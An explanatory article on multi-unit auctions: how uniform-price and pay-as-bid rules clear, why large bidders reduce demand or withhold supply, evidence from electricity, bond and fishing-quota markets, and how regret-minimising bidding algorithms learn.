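# What AI bidding agents do to multi-unit auctions

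## How does a multi-unit auction clear, and what software bids in one?

A multi-unit auction is a sale or purchase of several identical units in which each participant may bid for more than one. Governments use these auctions to sell bonds and carbon dioxide emission permits, and electricity markets use them to decide which power stations run and what they earn. Each participant states how many units it would buy or sell at each price, and the auctioneer combines these bids to determine how many units each participant trades and at what price.

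Software now writes many of those statements, most visibly in electricity, where some markets hold an auction every five minutes. Whether that changes prices depends on the software's objective and on the clearing rules, which make some kinds of bidding more profitable than others.

### From bids to a price

A buyer's bid schedule is a list of prices in falling order, one for each unit. In *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (Brânzei, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2024), a schedule of (3, 2) means that the buyer offers 3 for a first unit and 2 for a second. To sell K units, the auctioneer sorts all buyers' bids together from highest to lowest and gives one unit for each of the K highest bids. The sorted bids form a stepped demand curve, and the clearing price is the price at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity on sale.

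In real auctions, bids are for blocks of units. The *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026), from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the carbon market of eleven eastern US states, gives a worked example with 100,000 permits for sale. The highest bid is for 21,000 permits at $8.00, and the next is for 18,000 at $7.95. Further bids bring the running total to 62,000, then 83,000, and a bid at $7.40 brings it to exactly 100,000. The next bid, at $7.10, wins nothing but sets the price that every winner pays.

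The European Union's 2023 regulation on permit auctions has the platform add up volumes in the same way, but sets the price at the bid where the total "matches or exceeds" the volume on sale. With RGGI's numbers, the price would be $7.40 and the seller would receive $30,000 more.

RGGI and the European Union both run uniform-price auctions, in which every winning unit trades at the same clearing price. With K units for sale, RGGI sets that price at the highest losing bid, which is the (K+1)-st highest overall. This is called the first-rejected-bid rule. The European Union uses the last-accepted-bid rule, which sets the price at the lowest winning bid, the K-th highest.

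The two rules usually set the same price when bids come in large blocks. If the $7.40 bid had been for 20,000 permits, the bidder would have won 17,000 and lost 3,000. That bid would have been both the last accepted and the first rejected, so the price would have been $7.40 under either rule. In its notice, RGGI treats an exact match between bids and supply as unlikely. But bidders can choose their quantities with the rule in mind, so the choice of rule can still do harm even though exact matches are rare in ordinary bidding.

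The main alternative is the pay-as-bid auction, also called discriminatory, in which each winning unit trades at the price bid for it. Potfer and Perchet (2025), in *Comparing Uniform Price and Discriminatory Multi-Unit Auctions through Regret Minimization*, point out that the two formats differ only in their payment rules. The same set of bids therefore wins the same units in both.

### One auction under three rules

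Brânzei and colleagues give a small example with three units for sale. Bidder 1 values a first unit at 5 and a second at 2; bidder 2 values them at 4 and 1. Bidder 1 bids (2, 1) and bidder 2 bids (3, 2). In descending order, the bids are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so bidder 2 wins two units and bidder 1 wins one. Profit is the value of the units won minus the payment. The paper's example covers only the two uniform-price rules, but the pay-as-bid figures can be calculated from the same bids.

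| Rule | Price per unit | Bidder 1 (wins 1) | Bidder 2 (wins 2) | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last accepted bid | 2 | pays 2, profit 3 | pays 4, profit 1 | 6 |
| First rejected bid | 1 | pays 1, profit 4 | pays 2, profit 3 | 3 |
| Pay-as-bid | each winner's own bids | pays 2, profit 3 | pays 3 + 2, profit 0 | 7 |

The table holds the bids fixed, but sensible bidders would adjust their bids to the rule, so the last column doesn't rank the rules. Under pay-as-bid, bidder 2 could cut both its bids to 1.01, still win both units, and raise its profit from 0 to 2.98. Most of the theory of these auctions is about how far bids fall under each rule once bidders adjust.

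The allocation is also slightly inefficient, because the third unit went to bidder 2, who values it at 1, instead of bidder 1, who values it at 2. Bidder 2 had bid more than the unit was worth to it, and bidder 1 had bid less. Bidding below value on later units to keep down the price of earlier ones is called demand reduction, and it can be rational for a large buyer.

### Sellers' auctions are the same thing upside down

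In a wholesale electricity market, the bidders are mostly sellers. They submit offers, and the operator accepts them from the cheapest upwards until it has covered demand, so the last accepted offer is the most expensive. Each seller has a cost instead of a value, and its profit is the price minus that cost.

The auction otherwise works the same way when the bidders are sellers. Subtracting every number in the example from 6 turns the two buyers into two sellers with costs of (1, 4) and (2, 5), who offer their units at (4, 5) and (3, 4) to someone who needs three and will pay at most 6 for each. The offers sort as 3, 4, 4, 5, so seller 1 sells one unit and seller 2 sells two. At the last accepted offer of 4, their profits are 3 and 1. At the first rejected offer of 5, they are 4 and 3. Under pay-as-bid, they are 3 and 0. These are the same profits as in the table. A result about buyers who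 push a price down therefore also applies to sellers who push one up. The seller's counterpart of demand reduction is withholding, which means offering fewer units, or offering some at a very high price, to raise the price on the rest.

Some institutions use auctions both to sell and to buy. The UK Debt Management Office's *Official Operations in the Gilt Market* (2026) provides for ordinary sales of government bonds, known as gilts, and for reverse auctions in which the office buys gilts back and cancels them.

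### Who uses which rule

Uniform pricing, which the industry calls pay-as-clear, is standard in wholesale electricity, according to *Marginal Pricing Works* (2026) by Europex, the association of power exchanges. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes Australia's National Electricity Market, where regional auctions clear every five minutes at the price of the marginal accepted offer. Owners divide each generating unit's capacity among up to ten price bands. They must set the band prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but can move quantities between bands until just before dispatch if they give a verifiable reason.

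Governments sell debt under both uniform-price and pay-as-bid rules. According to the U.S. Treasury's *How Auctions Work*, the Treasury accepts bids from the lowest yield upwards, and all winners receive the highest yield it accepts. A low yield means a high price for the bond, so this is a last-accepted-bid auction with bids stated as yields. The UK Debt Management Office generally sells conventional gilts pay-as-bid, and sells index-linked gilts, whose payments follow inflation, at a uniform price equal to the lowest accepted bid.

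Under their official rulebooks, the American, British, European and Australian uniform-price auctions described here all take the price from the last accepted bid, and only RGGI takes it from the first rejected bid. Potfer and Perchet, however, call the first-rejected-bid rule the usual form of uniform pricing and the last-accepted-bid rule a less common variant. The two rules can have quite different equilibria, so the choice of rule affects how far some of the theory applies to these auctions.

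Most auctioneers also have rules that restrain the price or limit how much one bidder can win. RGGI's reserve price for 2026 is $2.69. RGGI also withholds permits when the price would fall below $8.41 and releases extra permits from a limited supply when the price would rise above $18.22. The European Union cancels an auction that would clear significantly below the secondary-market price. The U.S. Treasury caps a competitive bidder at 35% of the offering, and the UK Debt Management Office normally caps an institution's allocation at 25%.

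### The software

Faster markets leave more room for software. A battery in Australia takes part in 288 auctions a day, each with ten bands to fill for charging and ten for discharging. The European Union's regulation requires permit auctions at least weekly, with bidding windows of at least two hours. Only a natural person may submit, change or withdraw a bid, though a program may well calculate it.

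The bidding programs with a clear record of live use are optimisers that rely on forecasts. An optimiser uses data from the plant and the market to predict prices over the coming hours, calculates the schedule that would earn the most at those prices, and turns that schedule into bids. It need not learn from its own wins and losses. Packaged versions, called autobidders, construct and submit bids for an asset owner within limits the owner sets, such as how much risk to take or how hard to work a battery. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic do this for large batteries in Australia. Owners can in principle override the software, but Eschenbaum doubts they often do, because the calculation is so hard.

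Regret-minimising learners use past auctions to improve their bids. Regret is the gap between a learner's total profit and what the best fixed bid schedule would have earned in hindsight. The learner estimates how each possible schedule would have done in past auctions and shifts towards those that would have earned most. It may receive only bandit feedback, which is its own allocation and the price paid. Brânzei and colleagues designed such a learner for uniform-price auctions, and *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions* (Galgana and Golrezaei, 2023) studies the pay-as-bid version. So far, these programs have been used for multi-unit auctions only in theory and simulation.

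Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. After every auction, the program moves its estimate for the bid it just made slightly towards the profit it earned plus the value of the situation it is now in. Q-learning interests competition economists because this second term lets the program learn that an aggressive bid today leads to worse auctions tomorrow. A standard regret calculation misses this effect because it takes rivals' past bids as given. Eschenbaum cites several simulation studies in which reinforcement learners settled on prices above the competitive level.

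A simple Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and bid. The table soon becomes unmanageable when bids have ten bands and a battery can hold any amount of charge. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. A language-model agent receives a written description of the market and the results so far, and writes its next bids without needing prior training on that auction.

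Public evidence about these last three kinds of bidder in multi-unit auctions comes mostly from simulated markets, but firms may also use them in real ones. Eschenbaum notes that "autobidder" covers a range of products with different designs, and a trading desk would have little reason to announce a learning algorithm that made money.

### What to compare a price with

An observer needs a benchmark price to judge whether any of this software distorts a market. Three benchmarks are common.

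The competitive price is the price that would clear the market if everybody bid their true values or costs. In the small buyers' auction, the true values are 5, 4, 2 and 1, so any price from 1 to 2 makes demand equal to the three units on sale. Brânzei and colleagues observe that the last-accepted-bid rule sets the price at the top of that range and the first-rejected-bid rule sets it at the bottom. In electricity auctions, the true cost can be hard to see. A battery owner who sells stored charge at five o'clock cannot sell it at seven, so the cost includes the revenue given up from the later sale.

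A static Nash equilibrium is a set of bids in a one-off auction where no bidder can gain by changing only its own bids. Suppose that bidder 1 bids its true values, 5 and 2, and bidder 2 bids zero for both units. With no reserve price, bidder 1 wins two units, bidder 2 wins one, and the price is zero under either uniform rule. These bids are an equilibrium because neither bidder can do better. Bidder 1 already wins both its units at a price of zero. Bidder 2 earns 4, but to win a second unit it would have to outbid bidder 1's 2, so it would pay at least 2 for each unit and earn at most 1.

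The joint-profit maximum is the outcome the bidders would choose if they were a single firm. Here, that means the price is zero, each unit goes to the bidder who values it most, and total profit is 11. The equilibrium just described reaches this maximum.

The three units in this auction can sell for nothing without any collusion between the bidders. Each bidder wants only two units, so the other can always get one for free by bidding zero. No equilibrium of this auction has a positive price. In the sellers' version, the competitive range is 4 to 5, but the equilibrium price is 6, the most the buyer will pay, because the buyer needs three units and neither seller can supply more than two.

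This is market power, one participant's ability to move the price profitably without help from rivals. In tacit collusion, bidders keep prices away from the competitive level without communicating or agreeing, because each expects the others to react to its bids. It requires repeated auctions, since each bidder holds back in one auction for fear of what the others will do in the next.

Researchers do not always distinguish collusion from low-price equilibria. Brânzei and colleagues show that when there are more bidders than units, and every bidder wants all the units, the first-rejected-bid auction has static equilibria with prices at or near zero, while the last-accepted-bid auction has none with an arbitrarily low price. They describe the first-rejected-bid auction as susceptible to collusion. On the definitions above, though, bidders need no threat of retaliation to sustain those equilibria.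 They collude, if at all, in settling on one of them over an equilibrium with a higher price.

A high price may not reflect market power either. Removing one unit from the small buyers' auction raises the competitive range from 1–2 to 2–4, even though everyone still bids honestly. Bids that rise and fall together are also weak evidence of market power. Eschenbaum shows in a simple model that two batteries with the same forecasting software will raise their offers at the same moments, because the software predicts for both that stored energy will be worth more later. This happens even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately.

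Better evidence comes from profits that a bidder passes up. Suppose a battery owner could earn $100 more by offering idle capacity at the clearing price, but doing so would lower the price and reduce rivals' profits by $150. An owner who cares only about its own profit would offer the capacity. One that repeatedly withholds it is acting as if each dollar of its rivals' profit were worth at least 67 cents to it. Economists call the weight a bidder puts on its rivals' profits the conduct parameter. It runs from 0, for a bidder that ignores those profits, to 1, for one that values them as much as its own. A weight above zero could come from fear of retaliation, or from a single program that manages several owners' batteries as one fleet.

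## Why can a large buyer or seller gain by holding back?

A bidder that ignores its rivals' profits can still gain by buying or selling less than it wants. Buying or selling one more unit worsens the price on all its other units, and the loss on those can exceed the profit on the extra one. The examples below are one-off auctions, so a program that competently maximises its owner's profit should find bids that hold back without any collusion.

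### A buyer who gives up the second unit

Two buyers compete for two units, and both value each unit at 10. Under the first-rejected-bid rule, the price is the third-highest bid. If both buyers bid truthfully, offering 10 for each unit, the price is 10 and neither makes a profit. If both bid 10 for one unit and 0 for the other, the third-highest bid is 0, so each buyer wins one unit at a price of 0 and earns 10.

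The second pair of bids is a static Nash equilibrium. If buyer 1 raises its second bid to 4, it still wins only one unit, but that losing bid now sets the price, so buyer 1's profit falls to 6. To win both units, buyer 1 has to outbid buyer 2's 10, which then sets the price of both units and leaves buyer 1 no profit. Bidding 10 costs buyer 2 nothing extra, because the bid doesn't set the price as long as it wins, but it makes the second unit too expensive for buyer 1.

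Truthful bidding is also an equilibrium. If buyer 1 alone drops its second bid to zero, three bids of 10 remain and the price stays at 10. Bids of (10, x) from both buyers are an equilibrium for any x from 0 to 10, with a price of x. The seller could therefore receive anything from 0 to 20 from the same two buyers under the same rule, and the theory of the one-off auction doesn't predict which amount. *Bidding behavior in multi unit auctions* (2016) credits Wilson (1979) and Back and Zender (1993) with first showing that demand reduction can be an equilibrium.

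Real buyers rarely know each other's values. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two buyers and two units. Each buyer values both units the same, at a privately known amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It is still an equilibrium for each buyer to bid their true value for the first unit and zero for the second.

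A buyer with a value of 60 might consider a second bid of 20. Raising that bid by 1 adds one percentage point to the chance of winning the second unit, which would bring a profit of about 40, so the expected gain is about 0.40. But there is an 80% chance that the rival's first bid is above 20, in which case the buyer wins only one unit and pays 1 more for it. The expected cost is therefore 0.80. In this example, the expected cost exceeds the expected gain at every second bid unless the buyer's value is 100, so the best second bid is zero.

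The two units then always go to different buyers, even though one buyer values both units more highly than the other does. Truthful bidding is again a second equilibrium, but Ausubel and colleagues show that it disappears if the second unit is worth any less than the first. The zero-price outcome is then the only equilibrium in which both buyers follow the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher.

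### What changes when the last accepted bid sets the price

Under the last-accepted-bid rule, the price in the two-unit auction is the second-highest bid. Bids of (10, 0) from both buyers now give a price of 10, because the high bids that protected each buyer's unit also set the price.

The price can be low only if one of the winning bids is low, and a rival can then win that unit by bidding slightly more. Suppose buyer 1 bids (10, 0) and buyer 2 bids (3, 0), so that each wins a unit at 3. Buyer 1 earns 7. If it raises its second bid to 3.01, it wins both units at 3.01 and earns 13.98. The same move is profitable at any price clearly below 10. If one buyer were winning both units at a low price, the other would outbid it for one of them. The only equilibrium price is therefore 10, give or take a cent.

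This argument holds only if a rival wants all the units. In the previous section's three-unit auction, each buyer wanted only two units, and the price could fall to zero under either rule.

Buyers may also bid below value, or "shade" their bids, under the last-accepted-bid rule. Suppose two buyers compete for two units, and each values a first unit at 10 and a second at 4. If they bid truthfully, the price is 10. But it is an equilibrium for each to bid 4.01 for the first unit and 4.00 for the second, which gives a price of 4.01. Winning a second unit would mean paying at least 4.02 for something worth 4, and lowering the first bid would risk losing a unit worth 10.

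*Equilibrium Strategies for Multi-unit Sealed-bid Auctions with Multi-unit Demand Bidders* (Vetsikas, 2014) explains the difference by counting the units whose price each bid can affect. Under the last-accepted-bid rule, a buyer's third bid can set the price of three units. Under the first-rejected-bid rule, a bid sets the price only if it loses, so the third bid affects at most two units. The first bid affects none under this rule, so the buyer has no reason to shade it. Under both rules, the incentive to shade grows with each further unit.

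### Which outcomes survive if buyers can move as a group?

Brânzei and colleagues use the core, a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. A set of bids is in the core if no group of bidders can change their bids together and make at least one member better off and none worse off, assuming everyone outside the group keeps bidding as before.

The theorem concerns the first-rejected-bid auction with more bidders than units, where every bidder places a positive value on every unit. All group-stable sets of bids result in a price of zero. Any division of the units among the bidders, even a very inefficient one, can occur in a group-stable outcome.

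Whenever the price is above zero, the bidders as a group can gain by all cutting their losing bids to zero and leaving their winning bids unchanged. The same bidders still win the same units, and every winner pays less.

In a variant where bidders can pay each other, the price is again zero, but the units now go to the bidders who value them most. No money changes hands in the stable outcome. High-value bidders could pay the others to lower their bids, but they can stop paying once the price reaches zero.

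The theorem identifies the outcome bidders would reach if they could coordinate, but it doesn't show that they will reach it when bidding separately. The model also has no reserve price, which would set a minimum price. Brânzei and colleagues mention that prices in RGGI's first-rejected-bid auction have been very low. That is weak evidence of coordination, since a generous supply of permits would also lower the price.

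### A supplier the market cannot do without

Sellers can gain even more, because electricity buyers often need a fixed amount at almost any price. Suppose demand is 150 MW for one hour. Two owners, A and B, each have a 100 MW plant that costs $20 per MWh to run. The price cap is $1,000 per MWh, and the last accepted offer sets the price.

If both owners offer at cost, the price is $20 and neither makes a profit. But B can supply only 100 MW, so the market needs at least 50 MW from A whatever A charges. Electricity regulators call such a supplier "pivotal." Suppose A offers at $1,000 and B at $20. The operator takes all of B's capacity and half of A's, and pays both the $1,000 price.

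- A sells 50 MWh at a margin of $980 and earns $49,000.
- B sells 100 MWh at the same margin and earns $98,000.

B has no reason to change its offer, since it already sells everything at the highest possible price. A could sell its full 100 MW by undercutting B, but B's offer would then be the last accepted and would set the price. If B's offer is L, A would earn 100 × (L − 20) by undercutting, which is more than its current $49,000 if L is above $510. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium only if B offers $510 or less. B's low offer serves the same purpose as the buyers' bids of 10. It costs B nothing and makes it unprofitable for A to take more of the market.

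A keeps the price up but earns only half as much as B. Each owner would prefer the other to keep the price up, and in a second equilibrium the roles are reversed. Both owners earn more in either equilibrium than they would by offering at cost.

A third owner with another 100 MW plant would remove this market power. Any two plants could then cover the 150 MW, so if the others offered at $20, an owner asking $1,000 would sell nothing. The same is true with only two plants if demand falls to 100 MW or less. Market power in electricity can therefore appear and disappear over a day as demand changes, even if plant ownership doesn't.

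The high-price equilibrium does not hold under pay-as-bid. B is now paid its own offer price, so it would raise its offer from $20 to $999, still sell all 100 MW, and earn $97,900. A would then earn more by selling 100 MW at $998 than by selling 50 MW at $1,000. The owners would keep undercutting each other until offers approached $510. At that price, selling 100 MW earns no more than selling 50 MW at the $1,000 cap, so one owner would return to $1,000 and the undercutting would begin again.

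No pair of fixed offers is stable, so in equilibrium the owners choose their offers at random between $510 and $1,000, and each earns $49,000 on average. In this example, pay-as-bid lowers the average price buyers pay by about a third, from $1,000 to about $673 per MWh. The price is still more than thirty times the cost because both plants are still needed to meet demand.

### Shading under pay-as-bid

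A buyer that bids its full value in a pay-as-bid auction makes no profit even when it wins. To profit, it has to bid lower, and each reduction increases what it earns if it wins but makes winning less likely.

In Ausubel and colleagues' example with private values from 0 to 100, each buyer bids half its value for both units in equilibrium. A buyer with a value of 60 who bids 30 wins 60% of the time, for an expected profit of 18 per unit. Bidding 40 would win 80% of the time but earn only 20 per win, for an average of 16. Bidding 20 would also average 16.

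Both buyers bid well below their values, but they shade their bids by the same proportion on both units, so the units still go to the buyer who values them more. Inefficiency comes from uneven shading. Under uniform pricing, a large buyer shades its bids most on its last units, so it can lose them to a small buyer who values them less.

Ausubel and colleagues prove that this happens in nearly every uniform-price auction of the kind they study, where each bidder has a constant value per unit up to a limit on how much it can use. An efficient equilibrium exists only if all the bidders have the same limit, the quantity on sale is an exact multiple of that limit, and the bidders would draw the same conclusions about value from the same information. Suppose five bidders can each use up to 30% of the supply. The three with the highest values would take 90%, leaving 10% for the fourth. The fourth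 bidder's unfilled demand would then set the price it pays for that 10%, giving it a reason to bid below its value.

Pay-as-bid can be efficient when bidders are alike, but generally isn't when their values come from different distributions. One buyer may then shade more than another and lose a unit that it values more highly. The seller's revenue can also go either way. The paper calculates expected revenue for three versions of the two-unit auction, in which each buyer values both units equally:

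| Range of private values | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, truthful equilibrium | Uniform price, demand reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buyers 0–100 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 0 |
| One 0–66.67, the other 0–133.33 | 61.19 | 55.56 | 0 |
| One 0–80, the other 40–80 | 61.99 | 73.33 | 0 |

Even if the buyers bid truthfully under uniform pricing, neither format always raises more revenue. The last column matters at least as much to an auctioneer, because the paper treats the zero-revenue equilibrium as just as plausible as the truthful one.

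The paper firmly ranks the two formats by revenue only under stronger assumptions. If the bidders are identical, each additional unit is worth less than the last by a constant amount, and bid schedules are straight lines, then pay-as-bid raises more on average than uniform pricing. This result takes the number of bidders as fixed. Uniform pricing leaves bidders with more profit, which can attract extra bidders, and the added competition can reverse the ranking. The paper concludes that the choice between the formats is an empirical question.

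### Do people bid this way?

Experiments confirm that people reduce demand in uniform-price auctions. Ausubel and colleagues cite laboratory work by Kagel and Levin, as well as sales of sports cards. In the card sales, demand reduction shrank with more bidders but did not disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) also reports that adding bidders or units can significantly weaken the effect.

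Large companies have sometimes been slow to see the advantage. In Germany's auction of mobile licences in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding early by asking for two blocks of spectrum instead of three. According to Ausubel and colleagues, it held out for about 40 more rounds, then bought two blocks and paid about $2 billion more. Three months later, nearly the same companies bid in Austria under essentially the same rules. All but one cut their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction closed at prices only 15% above the low starting level. Bidders in both auctions could watch each other from round to round, which made their task easier than that of bidders who submit sealed schedules.

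Bidding in the Faroe Islands' auctions of fishing quota was closer to the theory. *EPIC Fail* (Marszalec, Teytelboym and Laksá, 2018) studies sealed-bid, uniform-price sales of quota for cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish. The same three established companies took part each year. In 2016, with 600 tonnes on sale, two of them bid over 8 kroner per kilogram for a combined 550 tonnes. The three companies' other bids were for 25 tonnes at 3.06 kroner and 300 tonnes at 2.03. Their combined demand therefore fell steeply just before it reached the supply, like the two-unit bids of (10, 0). *EPIC Fail* calls this shape a crank-handle.

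Outsiders often spoiled the result. The authors calculated what the price would have been on the three companies' bids alone:

| Quota | Tonnes sold | Price without the entrant (kr./kg) | Price with the entrant (kr./kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian waters, 2016 | 600 | 2.03 | 3.06 |
| Russian waters, 2017 | 1,107 | 1.75 | 3.01 |
| Russian waters, three-year, 2018 | 227 | 1.82 | 3.20 |
| Russian waters, eight-year, 2018 | 453 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
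| Norwegian waters, one-year, 2018 | 874 | 1.85 | 3.10 |

A single entrant raised the price by 50% to 76% but gained almost nothing. In the three-year auction, it bid for all 227 tonnes and won 7. In three of the five auctions, it turned down the small quantity left for it.

Marszalec and colleagues interpret the pattern as collusion. In several auctions in 2018, each company's bids fell sharply at or very near the share of quota it had held before the auctions, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity to catch more. They can't be certain, because the companies' true demand might have dropped at those quantities, but coordination is the better explanation. The companies could have coordinated without an agreement or a threat of later punishment, since crank-handle bids can be an equilibrium of a single auction and the old quota shares were an obvious way to divide the fish.

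A short trial of pay-as-bid in March 2019 supports this explanation. In theory, high bids that deter a rival cost the bidder nothing under uniform pricing, but under pay-as-bid the bidder has to pay them. When one-year quota for blue whiting, an open-water fish, was sold this way, the companies' bids no longer had the crank-handle shape. Their bids for three-year and eight-year quota for the same fish, still sold at a uniform price, did. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there was only one pay-as-bid auction and the quotas differed in length.

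In electricity auctions, the theory predicts that a company will ask more for a plant when its other plants are already running, because they all receive the higher price. Wolfram (1997), in *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction*, found this in the daily auction for England and Wales. Offers were higher for plants likely to start after several others, and the larger of the two main suppliers asked more than the smaller, other things equal. Wolfram also found some evidence that offers for a given plant rose when its owner had more capacity available.

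The sums involved can be large. California's wholesale electricity bill rose from $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion a year later. Ausubel and colleagues cite an estimate by Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak that market power accounted for more than half of the increase.

In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortacsu and Puller used data on companies' costs and offers in Texas's hourly balancing market to calculate the bids that would have maximised profit. Companies with large stakes came close to those bids without help from rivals. Several smaller companies submitted schedules that were far too steep, so they asked too high a price for extra output and lost profitable sales. Better software might change little at the large companies but could make the small ones compete harder.

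The best bids in a realistic auction are hard to calculate. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) describe the equilibrium as typically intractable, because each bidder has private information about many units at once. Vetsikas developed a method for auctions in which bidders value each additional unit no more than the one before, and tested it with simulated trading agents. Agents using the equilibrium bids usually earned 5% to 25% more than agents using earlier rules of thumb, and in the few cases where they earned less, the difference was at most 1%. The method requires knowing the distribution of rivals' values, which a bidder in a real market would have to estimate from past auctions.

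## How well can an algorithm learn to bid from past auctions?

A bidder can learn from past auctions, as the regret-minimising programs described earlier do, instead of estimating its rivals' values. In the simplest case, a single learner knows its own values and can't influence its rivals' bids.

The usual measure of success is regret. Over T auctions, it is

Regret = max over b of Σ u(b, β_t) − expected value of Σ u(b_t, β_t)

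where both sums run over the auctions t = 1 to T. Here β_t stands for the rivals' bids in auction t, b_t for the learner's own schedule, and u for its profit. The first term is the total for the best fixed schedule, and the second is an expected value because the learner may choose its bids partly at random. If the learner earns 250 over 100 auctions and the best fixed schedule would have earned 300, its regret is 50, or 0.5 per auction. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if this average shrinks towards zero as the number of auctions grows.

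There are far too many possible bid schedules for an algorithm to try each one and record how well it does. With ten units and 100 possible prices, there are about 43 trillion schedules whose prices never rise from one unit to the next. Trying each one once in five-minute auctions would take about 400 million years.

### Turning schedules into paths

Brânzei and colleagues avoid this search by representing each schedule as a path through a graph. The graph has a column of points for each unit, with one point for each price. A path runs from the first column to the last, and each link leads to a point in the next column at the same price or lower. With ten units and 100 prices, the graph has about 45,000 links.

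The method works because a schedule's profit is the sum of separate amounts, one for each link. For example, bidder 2 in the small three-unit auction values its units at 4 and 1, bids (3, 2), and wins both.

| Link | First rejected bid (price 1) | Last accepted bid (price 2) |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 for the first unit to 2 for the second | (4 − 3) + 1 × (3 − 2) = 2 | (4 − 3) + 1 × (3 − 2) = 2 |
| From 2 for the second unit to 0 for a third | (1 − 2) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 1 | (1 − 2) + 2 × (2 − 2) = −1 |
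| Total profit | 3 | 1 |

The calculation starts by charging the bidder its own bid for each unit. If the bidder wins the second unit, the price is at most 2, so the first link refunds 1 on the first unit, the difference between the two bids. The second link refunds the difference between the lowest winning bid and the actual price on each of the two units. Each amount depends only on the rivals' bids and the two bids that the link joins.

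To find the best schedule for a series of past auctions, the program adds up each link's amounts and looks for the path with the highest total. It works backwards from the last column, recording the best continuation from each point, so it needs to check each link only once.

### Learning over paths

The program could use the bid schedule with the best record so far. Potfer and Perchet show that this works well when rivals' bids are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the auctioneer publishes those bids. But if the bids follow some other pattern, the program can keep switching to a schedule just as it stops being profitable.

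Brânzei and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses a schedule at random, using a rule called multiplicative weights. Each schedule has a weight, and the chance of playing it is proportional to that weight. After each auction, the algorithm multiplies each schedule's weight by e^(η × profit), where profit is what the schedule would have earned in that auction and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

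Suppose η is 0.1. Under the first-rejected-bid rule, bidder 2's bids of (3, 2) earned 3, so their weight rises by 35%. Bids of (3, 0) would have won one unit at a price of zero and earned 4, so their weight rises by 49%.

No computer could update 43 trillion weights after every auction. But a path's profit is a sum over its links, so its weight is a product of one factor per link. The program can therefore work on the links alone:

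1. It calculates each link's amount in the latest auction and multiplies the link's weight by e^(η × amount).
2. Working backwards from the last column, it calculates the total weight of all the paths that continue from each point.
3. It draws the first bid at random, in proportion to the total weight of the paths that start there.
4. It draws each later bid in the same way from the links that remain open.

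This gives every schedule exactly the same chance as if the program had stored all 43 trillion weights.

Pay-as-bid is simpler because the profit on each unit depends only on the bid for that unit. Galgana and Golrezaei attach the profits to the points instead of the links, which leaves 1,000 amounts to track in this example.

### How fast does regret fall?

The method above requires full information, where the auctioneer publishes every bid. Under bandit feedback, the learner receives only its own allocation and the price, so it can calculate amounts only for the links it played. It compensates by giving rare observations more weight, so a result from a link it plays one time in ten counts ten times. These estimates are right on average but noisy, which slows learning.

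With full information, regret grows in proportion to T^(1/2) in both uniform-price and pay-as-bid auctions. With bandit feedback, the regret bound was T^(3/4) for Brânzei and colleagues' uniform-price method and T^(2/3) for Galgana and Golrezaei's pay-as-bid method. The higher bound suggested that uniform-price auctions were harder to learn.

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (Potfer, Baudry and colleagues, 2024) showed that the gap came from the earlier method, by reaching T^(2/3) for uniform pricing too. Its approach uses the fact that the price is always either one of the learner's own bids or a rival's bid that falls between two of them. The result of one auction therefore also holds for every other schedule with the same bid, or the same two adjacent bids, in that place, so the learner learns more from each auction.

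No algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case. Researchers have proved matching lower bounds of T^(1/2) under full information and T^(2/3) under bandit feedback for both formats.

The table converts the rates into numbers, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible value of a single unit. It ignores constants and the effect of the number of units. The last column covers a year of five-minute auctions.

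| Growth of regret | 52 auctions | 10,000 auctions | 105,120 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) | 7 (14% per auction) | 100 (1%) | 324 (0.3%) |
| T^(2/3) | 14 (27%) | 464 (4.6%) | 2,227 (2.1%) |
| T^(3/4) | 19 (37%) | 1,000 (10%) | 5,838 (5.6%) |

The missing factors can be large. For K units, the improved bandit bound is proportional to K^(4/3) × T^(2/3) × log T. With ten units and 52 weekly auctions, that comes to almost 1,200 even if the remaining constant is 1. The learner could earn at most 520 if every unit were worth 1 and cost nothing, so the bound guarantees nothing after a year.

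These bounds hold even against the worst possible rivals, and learners usually do much better. Galgana and Golrezaei simulated 100,000 auctions with full information, in which three or five learners bid against each other for up to ten units. In both formats, the learners' combined profit was typically 0.3% to 1.2% below what their best fixed schedules would have earned.

The T^(2/3) rate also depends on how finely the learner divides the price range. A coarse grid may leave out the best bid, while a fine one takes longer to explore. For one unit and 10,000 auctions, using about 22 price levels makes the losses from these two problems roughly equal, at about 460 each.

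If the auction allows only certain prices, such as whole cents, there is no rounding loss and regret grows as T^(1/2) even with bandit feedback. But this helps little when the steps are small. With 1,000 price levels, regret is proportional to the square root of 1,000 × T, which is smaller than T^(2/3) only after a billion auctions.

### What a learner can read from the price

Suppose two units are on sale, the learner bids (10, 2), and its rivals' highest bids are 8 and 6. The learner wins one unit and, under the first-rejected-bid rule, pays 6. Since 6 is not one of its own bids, it must be a rival's. The learner can therefore calculate that any first bid above 6 would have won the unit at the same price.

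Under pay-as-bid, the learner pays its own bid of 10, so it learns nothing new from the payment. It can work out from its allocation only that the rivals' second-highest bid was no more than 10 and their highest was at least 2. To find out whether 7 would have been enough, it has to bid 7 in a later auction and risk losing the unit.

A uniform price reveals a rival's bid only when that bid falls between two neighbouring bids made by the learner. A wider gap between the learner's two bids reveals more. Uniform pricing has no advantage in the worst case, because the most profitable schedule then has two equal bids exactly where the learner needs information, and the learner has to give up profit to open a gap there.

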